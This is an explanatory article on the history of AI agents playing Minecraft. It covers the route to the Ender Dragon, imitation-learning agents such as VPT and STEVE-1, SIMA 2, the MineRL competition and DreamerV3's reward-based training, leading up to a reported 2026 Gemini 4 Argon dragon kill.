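# Gemini 4 Argon's Ender Dragon kill in the history of AI Minecraft agents

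## What it means to beat Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game in which players dig up a world of cubes and build with what they find. The Swedish studio Mojang released it in 2011, and it is the best-selling video game ever, with more than 425 million copies sold. Researchers have also used it for about ten years to test agents, which are AI systems that repeatedly observe the game, choose an action and see the result. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that four agents, all running its Gemini 4 Argon model, had killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, without human help. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu write in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) that, to their knowledge, no AI agents had completed the game on their own before. Judging that claim requires knowing the rules, the route to the dragon and what completion usually means, because each allows easier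 or harder versions of the feat.

### Survival mode

A Minecraft world consists of blocks one metre on a side. Breaking a block gives the player its material, which they can place somewhere else or combine with other materials to make tools (crafting). In Survival mode, the player starts with no items, a health bar of 20 points and a hunger bar that runs down over time. Monsters appear at night and in dark places. In Creative mode, the player has unlimited materials and almost nothing can hurt them, so killing the dragon there would prove very little about an agent's ability.

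A player who dies in survival mode drops everything they were carrying and reappears at the world's starting point, or at the last bed they slept in. The dropped items vanish after five minutes. The world stays as it was, including every tunnel, chest and portal, so a player can die hundreds of times and still finish the game. Death is final only in a variant called Hardcore.

Minecraft's four difficulty levels are Peaceful, Easy, Normal and Hard. On Peaceful, hostile monsters do not appear and the hunger bar never falls. On Easy, monsters appear and the player can starve, but monsters do less damage than on Normal and starvation damage stops at half health. On Normal, starvation leaves the player barely alive, and on Hard it kills. DeepMind's agents played on Easy.

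Minecraft generates each world from a number called the seed. The same seed in the same version of the game always gives the same map. There are 2^64 possible seeds, about 18 quintillion, so a player who uses a random seed has almost certainly never seen the map before, while a player who reuses a seed can know in advance where everything is. For this reason, speedrunners, who compete to finish the game as fast as possible, rank random-seed and set-seed runs separately.

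### The route from bare hands to the dragon

A player with empty hands can break a tree trunk but gets nothing from breaking stone, so the first pickaxe must be wooden. With it, the player can mine enough stone to make a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, the furnace turns the ore into iron, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which describes a research platform built on Minecraft, calls this order of materials (wood, stone, iron, diamond) the technology tree.

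All of that happens in the Overworld, the landscape of fields, caves and seas where every player starts. The dragon lives in another dimension, the End, and some of the materials needed to get there come from a third, the Nether, an underworld of rock and lava. Players enter the Nether through an upright frame of obsidian that they set alight. Obsidian is a black rock that forms where water meets still lava, and digging it out requires a diamond pickaxe or better, so diamonds seem necessary for reaching the dragon.

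*BlockStep, an A\* algorithm toward Minecraft optimal world traversal for speedrunning* (Braam, 2022), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, lists the minimum a player needs for a Nether portal: four pieces of iron, one flint, one log, and ten blocks of either obsidian or lava. Three of the iron pieces make a bucket, which the player uses to carry lava to the site and pour it into the shape of the frame, where water hardens it into obsidian. The fourth piece and the flint make the flint and steel that lights the portal.

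Getting a diamond is therefore an optional step at the same stage as building the Nether portal, and it requires one more tool. Diamond swords and armour help a great deal later, but a player can finish the game without them. Most AI research on Minecraft nevertheless stopped at the diamond, before any of the steps that make the dragon hard to reach. One reason was the software. Fan and colleagues point out that MineRL, the platform behind a yearly research competition to obtain a diamond, natively supported only the Overworld, so its agents could not go on to the Nether or the End. Expert players find a diamond in 20 to 30 minutes, according to Scientific American, and the Gemini team had diamonds within the first two hours of a run that took more than 27.

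In the Nether, the player looks for a fortress, where flying monsters called blazes live and throw fire. A dead blaze may drop a blaze rod, and each rod makes two portions of blaze powder. The player also needs ender pearls, which come from Endermen, tall creatures that teleport and attack anyone who looks at them, or from the Nether's piglins, which give random items in exchange for gold. Braam found that in version 1.16.1, about one trade in 21 returns pearls, four to eight at a time. One portion of powder and one pearl make an Eye of Ender.

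The player uses these eyes first to find the End portal and then to open it. A thrown eye flies toward the nearest stronghold, an underground ruin that, according to Braam, is never within a thousand blocks of the starting point. The eye shows the direction but not the distance, so the player throws eyes from two different places and searches near where their paths would cross. The End portal inside the stronghold is a ring of twelve sockets, and it opens only when every socket holds an eye.

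How many eyes that takes depends on luck. Each socket has a 10% chance of being full already, independently of the others. If X is the number of eyes the player has to supply, then

P(X = x) = C(12, x) × 0.9^x × 0.1^(12 − x),

where C(12, x) is the number of ways to pick x sockets out of twelve. The average is 10.8. Eight eyes are enough in fewer than 3% of worlds and ten eyes in 34%, while 28% of worlds require all twelve. A player who wants to be sure brings six blaze rods and twelve pearls, plus some spare for the eyes that break during the search.

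The same formula shows how much the choice of seed can matter. Only one world in a trillion has a portal with all twelve sockets already full, but there are 2^64 seeds, so Braam estimates that about 18 million such worlds exist in each version of the game. On one of those seeds, a player who knows where the stronghold is can reach the End without visiting the Nether, killing a blaze or making a single Eye of Ender. The players' guide *Tutorial:Complete main adventure* warns that blazes do not appear on Peaceful difficulty. Making Eyes of Ender requires blaze rods, so a player on Peaceful more or less has to use such a seed.

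The End is a group of islands over a bottomless void. According to the Minecraft Wiki, a player who enters can leave only by killing the dragon or dying, so they have to bring what they need with them. If they die, they lose it and have to make the trip again. The dragon circles the main island above a ring of obsidian pillars, which hold ten crystals that heal her whenever she flies near. The best speedrunners deal damage so quickly that they can leave the crystals intact. Slower players have to destroy them, by climbing the pillars or shooting from below, before they can make lasting progress in the fight.

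### What counts as finishing

Minecraft has no required goal, and many people play for years without visiting the End. Still, by firm convention, killing the Ender Dragon counts as finishing the game. Fan and colleagues equate the kill with "beating the game" in the traditional sense but note that the boss is optional, and Braam describes it as the one goal the community agrees on.

DeepMind adopted this convention and made defeating the dragon the only criterion in the agents' instructions. The evidence that they met it is a line in the server's log recording that one of the players had earned "Free the End", an advancement, or badge, that the game awards automatically. The dragon can die without a player earning it. Another players' guide, *Tutorial:Advancement guide/The End tab*, lists causes of death that do not count, including TNT set off by a circuit and exploding beds, which speedrunners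 use as bombs in the End. The log line is therefore evidence that a player killed the dragon, and not only that it died.

Speedrunners also require the player to leave through the exit portal that opens in the middle of the island when the dragon dies. In their most popular category, a run is complete when the player enters the portal and the credits roll. For Bedrock Edition, the version of the game on phones and consoles, a rule quoted in the forum thread *Minecraft Bedrock Edition Speedrun* stops the clock at the frame where the screen begins to fade on leaving the End. The walk to the portal is trivial compared with everything before it, but a run that ends with the dragon's death beats the game only if killing the dragon is enough, and speedrunners would not count it as complete.

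The conditions under which an agent kills the dragon matter more than the last few steps. The speedrunners' rulebook, *Minecraft: Java Edition Speedrunning Rules*, allows Easy, Normal or Hard difficulty and bars Peaceful except in categories set aside for it. It also forbids console commands, which can teleport a player or create items, and any change to the game's code that gives an unfair advantage. An agent can kill the dragon under much looser conditions, so two reports of "beating Minecraft" may describe quite different achievements.

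### Two ways of playing

One condition, how the player connects to the game, doesn't arise in ordinary play between humans. Some agents use the screen interface, which means they see the picture a person would see and act with a keyboard and mouse. Others use a programming interface, where code reads the game's data directly and carries out whole actions with single commands, such as "dig this block of iron ore".

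With the screen interface, the agent has to find the ore in the picture, walk up to it, select the pickaxe, move the mouse until the crosshair rests on the block, and hold down the left button. The agents in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) act 20 times a second, and a stone pickaxe takes a little over a second to break iron ore. The agent must therefore choose to keep the button down and the mouse still more than twenty times in a row, because letting go early means starting the block again. Crafting is even more awkward, because the agent has to drag each item into the right slot with the cursor. According to *VPT*, this interface makes most simple tasks nearly impossible for an agent that learns from scratch by trial and error.

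With a programming interface, mining iron ore takes a few lines of code. The program looks up the coordinates of the nearest ore, then makes the player walk there and dig. DeepMind's agents worked this way, through PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer*, an open-source JavaScript library for controlling Minecraft players. Mineflayer connects to a game server and exchanges messages with it as an ordinary copy of the game would, but it doesn't need to draw a picture. A program can use it to look up nearby blocks and creatures, check the player's health and inventory, dig, build, craft, attack and chat. According to its documentation, it can find any block in milliseconds. A separate plugin, pathfinder, handles walking to distant spots by working out a route around obstacles.

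Mineflayer gives agents information that no human player could see, such as the location of ore behind solid rock, as Faldor and colleagues acknowledge. The library can carry out a command to dig a block, but it includes no strategy for playing the game, such as getting iron before the portal or hunting blazes. An agent that works through code doesn't have to interpret the screen or aim, but it still has to decide what to do next and write a program that does it.

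Many research systems fall between these extremes. In MineDojo's simulator, the agent sees the screen, but it also receives its exact position, its inventory and the contents of a small cube of blocks around it, and it crafts items by giving a recipe number. Baker and colleagues note that earlier projects also replaced crafting and attacking with ready-made commands. Agents in two papers that both report obtaining a diamond may therefore have faced different tasks.

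### Why researchers wanted the dragon

Fan and colleagues give several reasons for using Minecraft in AI research. Most games that researchers had used before, such as the Atari titles or Go, have a score or a winner, and an agent can become superb at one of them without being able to do anything else. Minecraft has no fixed storyline or built-in reward, so researchers can set thousands of different tasks in the same world. Because the game generates new terrain for each seed, they can also test an agent on a map it has never seen. Players have also written about and filmed the game extensively. The MineDojo team collected 6,735 wiki pages, more than 340,000 Reddit posts and more than 730,000 YouTube videos with a total running time of 33 years, because they thought an agent should be able to learn from other players' experience as humans do.

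Their platform also gave research agents access to the Nether and the End, which made a complete game possible. One of its more than 3,000 tasks, "Playthrough", has a category of its own. The agent starts barehanded in a new world and has to defeat the Ender Dragon. Software can check success automatically from the game state. Fan and colleagues estimated that the task would take hundreds of thousands of steps, noted that a regular human player may need many days, and listed it as one of their "moonshot goals".

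Their own results show how far off it was in 2022. They trained agents on twelve short tasks, including fighting an Enderman, the creature that drops the pearls. No training method won that fight in more than 0.3% of attempts on average. Even after agents had learned to find diamonds, Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind *Video PreTraining*, told Scientific American that killing the dragon was an even bigger target.

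## Agents trained on recorded human play

The diamond-finding agents that Clune helped to build began by imitating people. In imitation learning, researchers record people doing a task and train a neural network to predict, from what a person could see at each moment, what that person did next. The result is a policy: a rule that turns what an agent observes into its next action. At every step the policy gives each possible action a probability, and training raises the probability of the action the person took. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that minimises

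−Σ log π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t),

where a_t is the person's action at step t and o_1 to o_t are the frames they had seen by then. The sum is small when the policy gave high probabilities to what people really did. Nothing in it measures success, so the policy copies clumsy play along with good play.

Even clumsy play is a much better starting point than random play. An agent has to hold the attack button for 60 steps to chop one log. If it decided by coin toss at each step, its chance of holding the button for all 60 would be (1/2)^60, less than one in a quintillion.

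Online videos are hard to train agents on because they show the screen but not the keys the player pressed. When OpenAI announced its Video PreTraining (VPT) project in 2022, it pointed out that language models don't have this problem, because the action they learn to predict is the next word in the text. Online platforms had stored players' moves for chess, Go and StarCraft, but Minecraft had no such archive. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* estimates that paying people to create one large enough would have cost millions of dollars.

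### Inferring the missing keys

OpenAI hired players through a freelancing site at $20 an hour and gave them a version of Minecraft that saved every keypress and mouse movement along with the picture. It used these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers from video which keys the player was pressing. OpenAI then used the model to reconstruct the keys in a larger archive of video.

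Labeling the actions in a video is easier than imitating the player because the labeling network can look ahead. When a player faces a tree, the earlier frames may not show whether the player intends to chop it down, but cracks spreading across the trunk over the next second show that the attack button was down. The network reads 128 frames at a time, or 6.4 seconds, and labels only the middle 64, so nearly every label draws on frames from both sides. On recordings by paid players that it had not trained on, it got 90.6% of keypresses right and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement.

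OpenAI then searched the web for videos with phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners". Many results were unusable because they came from Creative mode or a games console, or had a channel logo or the player's face over the picture. Paid workers sorted 8,800 sample frames into clean and unclean, and a classifier trained on their answers picked out the clean stretches of video. The inverse dynamics model labelled those stretches with keypresses, so a policy could learn from them by ordinary imitation.

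| Stage of VPT | What the network learned from | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring keys | Paid play with recorded keys | 1,962 |
| General imitation | Web video with inferred keys | about 70,000, out of 270,000 found |
| Imitation of early play | The openings of new games, from the same web video | about 3,000 |
| Imitation of house-building | Paid play with recorded keys | about 420 |
| Reward | The agent's own play | about 230,000 |

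The method did not need all 1,962 hours. Baker and colleagues trained policies on labels from weaker inverse dynamics models and found little or no gain beyond 100 hours of paid play, which would have cost about $2,000.

### What imitation achieved

The general policy had half a billion weights and took nine days to train on 720 graphics processors. Human players press nothing about 35% of the time, while they think or step away. The first policies trained to imitate them exaggerated this habit, often sitting idle for more than 95% of the game, so the researchers had to cut idle frames from the training data.

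In hour-long runs in new worlds, the finished policy felled trees, turned the logs into planks and sometimes made a crafting table, the workbench that most tools require. It also swam, hunted animals for food and "pillar-jumped", repeatedly jumping and placing a block underfoot to gain height. But it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players, and never advanced further up the technology tree.

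OpenAI then fine-tuned the policy by training it further on two smaller, more specialised sets of recordings, each used separately. After training on the openings of new games from the web, the policy made 2.5 times as many crafting tables but learned no new skills. The other set showed paid players building a simple house within ten minutes. Many of them spent the first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools, and the policy learned to do the same. A proficient player takes a median of 2.3 minutes, or 2,790 actions, to reach stone tools. VPT got no further than this by imitation alone, and it reached stone tools only when the general training had used all 70,000 hours.

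### What reward added

OpenAI then switched to reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays, receives numerical rewards for certain results and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to them. The goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new world with no items. An agent would almost never do that by chance, so the researchers rewarded 15 items along the way, from an eighth of a point for a log to 4 points for an iron pickaxe and 8 for the diamond one. Training ran for about 1.4 million episodes, each a bounded attempt after which the game reset.

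How far the agent got depended on its initial weights. An agent that began with random weights never learned to collect logs reliably. One that began from the general imitation policy learned every step up to mining iron ore and building a furnace, but not how to smelt the ore. The agent that began from the early-play policy made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe, which no agent had done before, in 2.5%.

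Paid players with the same goal got those three items in 57%, 15% and 12% of their attempts. Baker and colleagues therefore call the agent human-level at iron pickaxes and diamonds, but people made the diamond pickaxe about five times as often. The usual estimate of how long a person needs to make one is 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 a second. The true median must be longer, because fewer than half of the players' 20-minute attempts succeeded. The agent had 10 minutes per episode, and in one episode out of forty it made a diamond pickaxe, which most proficient players can't do in 20 minutes.

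Reward supplied every step from iron onward, but it depended on habits that imitation had put there first. The researchers tested this by removing one part of the training, a penalty on moving away from the imitation policy:

penalty = ρ × KL(π_imitation, π),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ, and ρ starts at 0.2 and shrinks as training goes on. Without the penalty, the agent learned to get logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables and then stopped improving. The likely reason is that while it practised chopping wood, it lost the half-learned skills that it would need later and that had not yet earned it anything.

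Imitation also helped where the reward encouraged mistakes. An agent can earn the points for cobblestone fastest by digging straight down as soon as it has a wooden pickaxe, but it then leaves behind the crafting table it needs for the next tool. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes another such problem, "ghost-crafting", which affected agents that started from the general policy but not those that started from the early-play policy. The suggested explanation is that the early-play videos repeatedly showed people carrying out the basic steps correctly.

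The list of 15 rewarded items is also a plan that people wrote. To train the same agent to kill the Ender Dragon, someone would have had to add the Nether portal, blaze rods and Eyes of Ender to the list, and make episodes many times longer than ten minutes.

### Teaching the policy to take instructions

A VPT policy plays the way people in its videos tend to play, and it cannot follow instructions. Baker and colleagues added the speech from the videos as an extra input, but words then steered the policy only weakly. In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) got much better control over short tasks with $60 of extra computing.

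STEVE-1 needed recordings labelled with the player's goal, but very few were available. It therefore used hindsight relabelling, which treats the end of a stretch of recorded play as what the player had been trying to do. Play that ends in front of a half-chopped tree becomes an example of how to reach a half-chopped tree. STEVE-1 described these endings with MineCLIP, a network from the MineDojo project that converts short clips and sentences into lists of numbers, so that a clip and a sentence about the same thing get similar lists. It then fine-tuned VPT on about 750 hours of play, most of it from OpenAI's paid players, to predict each action from the frames and the goal together.

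The resulting policy would pursue a goal shown to it as a video clip. A second, smaller network translated written instructions into lists of numbers like those used to represent clips. It needed only 2,000 hand-labelled examples, which together cover less than half an hour of play, plus some that software added.

Even so, the policy often ignored the instruction and did whatever players usually do. Lifshitz and colleagues corrected this with a trick from image generators. At each step they computed the policy's scores for every action twice, with and without the goal, and exaggerated the difference:

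score = (1 + λ) × score with goal − λ × score without goal.

The agent gives extra weight only to actions that the goal makes more likely. With the best settings, it collected 15 times as much wood as it did with λ, which controls this extra weight, set to zero.

STEVE-1 did well at one-step tasks that a player can do in the first two and a half minutes of play, such as digging a hole or chopping a tree. Told to get dirt, it collected 75 times as much as a VPT agent with no instructions. The prompt's wording also mattered. STEVE-1 collected about 9 blocks on average when told "get dirt" and about 27 when the prompt repeated the request in five different ways.

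The agent almost never succeeded at two-step tasks when asked for the end result directly, such as making planks, which required gathering logs first, or building a tower, which required gathering dirt first. When the researchers gave it the two steps in order, switching after a fixed time, it made planks in 70% of attempts and built a tower in 50%. The paper's headline figure of 12 tasks out of 13 includes these two, for which people did the planning.

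Chaining instructions would not have got STEVE-1 very far toward killing the dragon. If each of ten steps independently worked 70% of the time, all ten would work in about 3% of attempts. A good player would notice a failed step and repeat it, but STEVE-1 moved on when the timer ran out. *Apprentice* (2026) describes another weakness of imitation, which is that errors compound in unseen states. A small mistake puts the agent in a situation rarely or never shown in the recordings, where it is more likely to make another.

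### SIMA 2: Minecraft without Minecraft training

Google DeepMind trained its agent SIMA (2024) on recordings from many 3D games, and it learned to follow hundreds of short instructions such as "Go to the campfire". *SIMA 2* (December 2025) introduced a successor built around Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast language model. The agent receives the instruction and recent frames of the game, with no hidden game data, and writes text that software converts into keypresses, clicks and mouse movements. Because its output is text, it can also reason in words before acting and talk to the user.

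Most of the training data was recordings of human play that included key presses. In some sessions, one person gave live instructions and another carried them out, so the instructions always came before the actions they were meant to explain. The recordings contained no reasoning, so the larger Gemini Pro generated suitable thoughts and dialogue for a small number of them. After imitation learning, the agent went through a round of reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check.

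The training on play was essential. Without it, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks in the training games and Gemini Pro on 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. General language models in 2025 could explain how to play a game but could hardly operate one through the screen interface. The dragon-killing agents of 2026 did not need the screen interface because they wrote programs for Mineflayer.

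DeepMind tested SIMA 2 in Minecraft, which it had kept out of the agent's training on play, including the reinforcement learning. The test used 50 MineDojo tasks in fighting, gathering and toolmaking, each with 15 starting configurations. SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50, including collecting coal and killing zombies and skeletons. The original SIMA completed two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2's overall success rate was more than ten percentage points higher. The count of 26 does not show how reliably the agent completed each task. The 50 tasks also did not include MineDojo's "Playthrough" task, which ends with the dragon.

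For comparison, DeepMind recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft, and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic mechanics. These players succeeded about 19% of the time on their first attempt at a representative 16 of the tasks. The researchers warn against reading much into the comparison, since people tended to run out of time while the agents explored badly. The agent was also less of a newcomer than the people, because Gemini had learned about Minecraft from the web before it was trained to play games. The researchers were partly testing whether SIMA 2 could use that knowledge, but it had to transfer its handling of the controls from other games.

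*SIMA 2* lists long tasks with many steps among the agent's remaining weaknesses. The agent has a short memory because a longer one would slow its reactions. DeepMind partly addressed this by having Gemini Pro, a larger model, review the recent video at intervals, write itself a summary and give SIMA 2 its next instruction. In a demonstration in another game, the two models built a campfire by following a diagram.

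### Successors in 2026

Some newer projects have mainly used more recordings. *NitroGen* (2026) presents a policy trained by imitation on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, and the players' actions were again extracted automatically. The company Pantograph stayed with Minecraft and used about 500,000 hours of video, seven times as much as VPT. According to Alex, one of its founders, the model learned to fight creepers (Minecraft's exploding monsters), build walls and explore until it found a place or object it had been shown. It still needed about 2,000 hours of play with recorded key presses, roughly as much as OpenAI had used.

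Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026) worked on the weakness that STEVE-1 exposed. In *HiSTEVE 1.0*, they argue that policies such as VPT and STEVE-1 have no lasting record of what they have done and cannot reason about which steps depend on others. Their agent has two levels. At the upper level, a vision-language model records progress and picks the next small task. At the lower level, a single policy carries out the task with keyboard and mouse. A third network checks for signs that the task is finished. The upper level then checks the screen and decides whether to go on, try again or change the plan.

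With this checking, the full system achieved its long-term goals more than twice as often as a version that used the same keyboard-and-mouse policy but switched tasks after a fixed time, as STEVE-1 had done. HiSTEVE scored 85.0% on MineStudio Bench, a benchmark of short Minecraft tasks, 20 points above the best competitor in the comparison. It scored 37.4% on a second benchmark, OpenHA, where it led by only 0.6 points. It can also make an iron pickaxe from scratch. That is well short of reaching the Nether, and less advanced than the diamond pickaxe that VPT's agent occasionally made in 2022, although that agent was trained for that one goal and could not take instructions.

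Scripted programs can also provide the demonstrations. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) describes a system that generates small games, each designed to exercise a particular skill. It records the key presses as scripted programs play the games, and a policy then learns to imitate them. *Apprentice* also uses programs as demonstrators, and has them evaluate the agent's individual steps. This could help with compounding errors, because a program can show what to do from a bad position that a skilled human player rarely gets into.

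Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, tried to train an agent without recorded human keypresses. Their agent, Mirror, has two networks. The first learned from 2,946 hours of OpenAI's recordings, with the keys removed, to generate video of what a skilled player would see next. The second predicts which keys would produce that video, and the agent presses them. At first the predictions are almost random, and the game doesn't match the video. But each attempt produces a record of the keys pressed and the frames that followed, and the second network trains on it. As its predictions improve, the agent can follow the generated video further into the game, where it collects new examples. Some random variation in the keys gets it past steps it hasn't yet mastered, such as breaking its first block.

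After about 140 hours of play, with no recorded keys and no rewards, Mirror made a stone pickaxe in 72.7% of one-hour episodes and an iron pickaxe in 15.6%, but it found no diamonds. The video network could not keep track of an hour-long task, so a hand-written program used the agent's inventory and health to choose which item it should get next.

When Ryu and colleagues trained the second network on OpenAI's recorded key presses instead, Mirror found diamonds in 5.5% of episodes, compared with 0.7% for Dreamer 4, an agent that practises inside a learned simulation of the game. They call this the best result so far for agents that learn from recordings without playing during training. The 5.5% figure comes from about seven successes in 128 episodes. After 230,000 hours of rewarded play, VPT's agent had found diamonds in almost 20% of episodes a sixth as long.

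In another experiment, Mirror did obtain diamonds without recorded keys. The researchers replaced the imagined video with frames from a second copy of the game, in which the VPT agent that OpenAI had fine-tuned by reward played ahead from Mirror's current position. Mirror learned to reproduce what it saw and found its first diamonds after about 80 hours.

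## Agents trained by reward

The VPT agent that Mirror followed had found its diamonds through rewarded play, but it began that training with habits copied from people. Other researchers tried to reach the diamond with much less human play, or with none. In reinforcement learning, the game returns a reward, r_t, after each action. It is zero most of the time, and training looks for the policy with the largest expected return:

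R_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ is a little below 1, so a reward counts for less the later it comes. An agent can't learn from a reward it has never received, whatever the discount.

### Why random play doesn't find diamonds

An untrained agent acts more or less at random. With 25 actions to choose from, its chance of holding the attack button for the 60 steps needed to break a log is (1/25)^60, or about one in 10^84. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) do the same calculation with 400 steps in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* and get 10^−560. That estimate is too low, because 400 steps are 20 seconds of play and breaking a log takes only 3. Still, an agent could not learn to break a log by luck at either probability.

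Researchers can remove this obstacle by making blocks break faster, but an agent must still obtain a chain of other items before a diamond, eleven on the usual list. Suppose it had a one-in-ten chance of getting each of the twelve items once it had the one before. It would reach the diamond in one episode out of 10^12, which at 30 minutes per episode is about 57 million years of play. If only the diamond earned a reward, the agent would have almost nothing to learn from in that time. Rewarding every item would give it a first reward after about ten episodes, and once it had learned to collect logs reliably, it would soon make planks by chance. VPT used milestone rewards of this kind for 15 items.

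Standard algorithms struggled to collect even the first item, logs. In *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, Guss, Codel and colleagues (2019) put agents in a forest with an iron axe and counted the logs they collected, up to 64. Agents acting at random collected 3.8. A deep Q-network, which learns to estimate the return of each possible action, collected 3.7 in its best 100 episodes. A network that imitated recordings of human players collected 44, and people collected all 64.

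### The MineRL competition

Guss and colleagues ran that test while preparing a competition to train an agent that obtains a diamond. Reinforcement learning had recently produced strong players of Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II, but they needed huge amounts of practice. DeepMind's StarCraft agent had used 200 years of play. Few laboratories could afford that much practice, so the organisers strictly limited it and supplied human examples to compensate.

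Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) collected the examples for *MineRL* by opening a public Minecraft server. Players agreed to be recorded, installed a plugin and earned in-game money for tasks such as chopping trees or obtaining a diamond. The plugin saved every message between the player's copy of the game and the server, so the researchers could later redraw a session with different graphics. The first release held more than 500 hours of play and over 60 million pairs, each matching a game state with the player's action.

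In the competition, an agent started with no items and had 15 minutes. It earned points the first time it obtained each item on a list: 1 for a log, 8 for a wooden pickaxe, 32 for a stone pickaxe, 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for a diamond. The agent received a 64-by-64-pixel image and a count of the relevant items it was carrying, and it could craft with a single command.

*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes the rules of the final round. Teams submitted a training program, and the organisers ran it from random weights for up to six days. The program could use at most 8 million frames of play, or about 110 hours; VPT's agent later had roughly 2,000 times as much. The organisers replaced the game's textures with ones the teams had never seen, and deleted any file larger than 4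 megabytes in case it contained a trained network. They also banned hand-written strategy, such as switching skills after collecting a certain number of logs.

More than 1,000 people registered, but no agent obtained a diamond. The winning team, CDS, averaged 61.61 points over 100 episodes. An agent that made a stone pickaxe and a furnace in every episode but never found iron would have averaged 99. In its best episode, CDS's agent obtained what Milani and colleagues call "the penultimate prerequisite item". Going by the reward list, this is an iron ingot, although they may mean the iron pickaxe.

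Human recordings helped a great deal under these limits. CDS trained its agent on a mixture of recordings and the agent's own play, and adjusted the proportions during training. The second-placed team scored 42.41 with an agent that learned only from the recordings. The ninth-placed team used only reward and scored 7.87, slightly more than the 7 points an agent earns for getting a log, planks and a crafting table. The teams' methods differed in other ways as well, so the recordings may not account for the whole gap.

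The organisers set the same task again the next year, according to *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021). *SEIHAI* (2021) describes a later entry that used a separate agent for each stage. Iron ore can be anywhere underground, so the agent for that stage searched partly at random. It succeeded only about 7% of the time, so the agents for later stages rarely had the iron they needed.

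### DreamerV3: practising on predictions

DreamerV3, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, was the first agent to collect diamonds without learning from human play. It is built around a world model, a network that predicts what will follow an action. With a good world model, an agent can try many more actions than it could in the game itself. DreamerV3 keeps playing throughout its training while it learns in three ways.

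**Learning the world model.** The agent stores up to 5 million recent steps of play, and training draws short stretches from this store. An encoder compresses each picture and the agent's other inputs into a code, z_t. A second network keeps a running summary, h_t, of what has happened so far:

h_t = f(h_(t−1), z_(t−1), a_(t−1)),

where a_(t−1) is the last action. From the summary alone, the world model predicts the code of the picture that is about to arrive. From the summary and the code together, it predicts the reward and whether the episode will continue, and it tries to redraw the picture. Training reduces the errors in these predictions. Since every picture gives the model something to predict, it also learns during long stretches without reward. On a set of 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that the agent's performance depended mainly on this learning from pictures and other inputs,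 and much less on what the world model learned from rewards.

The agent practises on futures predicted by its world model. Starting from a stored moment, a policy network called the actor picks an action and the world model predicts the resulting code and reward. This repeats for about 15 steps, which cover less than a second of game time. The agent can rarely reach a diamond in that time, so a third network, the critic, estimates the return after the last predicted step.

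**Updating the policy.** Training then adjusts the actor to reduce

−Σ (R_t − v_t) log π(a_t | s_t),

where s_t is the world model's summary and code at step t, R_t is the return in the predicted future and v_t is the return the critic had expected. If an action turned out better than expected, its probability goes up. The full formula also scales down very large returns and adds a small bonus for varied actions, so that the agent keeps exploring.

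Dreamer imagines future scenarios only during training, although Scientific American describes it as doing so to guide its decisions. When it plays, the actor chooses each action directly, without simulating what comes next.

For the diamond task, Hafner and colleagues adapted the MineRL competition's software. In each episode, the agent got 1 point the first time it obtained each of 12 items: a log, planks, sticks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a furnace, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. It also lost 0.01 points for each heart of health it lost and gained 0.01 for each heart it regained. Each episode began in a new world and ended after 36,000 steps (30 minutes) or when the agent died. The researchers sped up mining so that blocks broke within a few steps, and they kept the single-command crafting.

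Each training run lasted 100 million steps. The *Nature* paper equates this with about 100 days of game time, but at 20 steps a second this is 58 days, or roughly 1,400 hours. The agent played 64 games in parallel, so training took about nine days on one graphics processor. Scientific American's "nine days of continuous play" matches this training time, but the agent played far longer. The website for Hafner and colleagues' project, *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, shows the first diamond the agent collected, which came after 30 million steps, or 17 days of play.

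All ten DreamerV3 training runs found at least one diamond. Three rival algorithms, which the researchers tuned for the task, got as far as the iron pickaxe but never found a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the preprint of the same study, reports that DreamerV3 found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training. DreamerV3's average score was 9.1 out of about 12, compared with 7.1 for the best rival.

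### How much "from scratch" covers

Hafner and colleagues say that DreamerV3 collects diamonds "from scratch without human data or curricula". A curriculum is a sequence of training tasks that gets harder as the agent improves. The description is accurate as far as it goes, since the networks started with random weights and never saw a person play. The researchers used the same settings for more than 150 other tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots.

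The agent did have the list of milestones, though, and the people who wrote it knew how to get a diamond. The list mattered because DreamerV3 discounts distant rewards heavily. Its discount factor is γ = 0.997, so a reward loses half its weight in about 12 seconds of play. A diamond 20 minutes away is 24,000 steps away, and its weight is 0.997^24,000, or about 5 × 10^−32, which is practically nothing to an agent with empty hands. The agent collects logs because a log earns a point soon, and then makes planks for the same reason.

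Only the first log in an episode earned a point, but a wooden pickaxe takes several, so the agent had to learn to keep collecting logs without earning more points for them. It could tell which milestones it had already reached because one of its inputs recorded the most it had held of each item during the episode.

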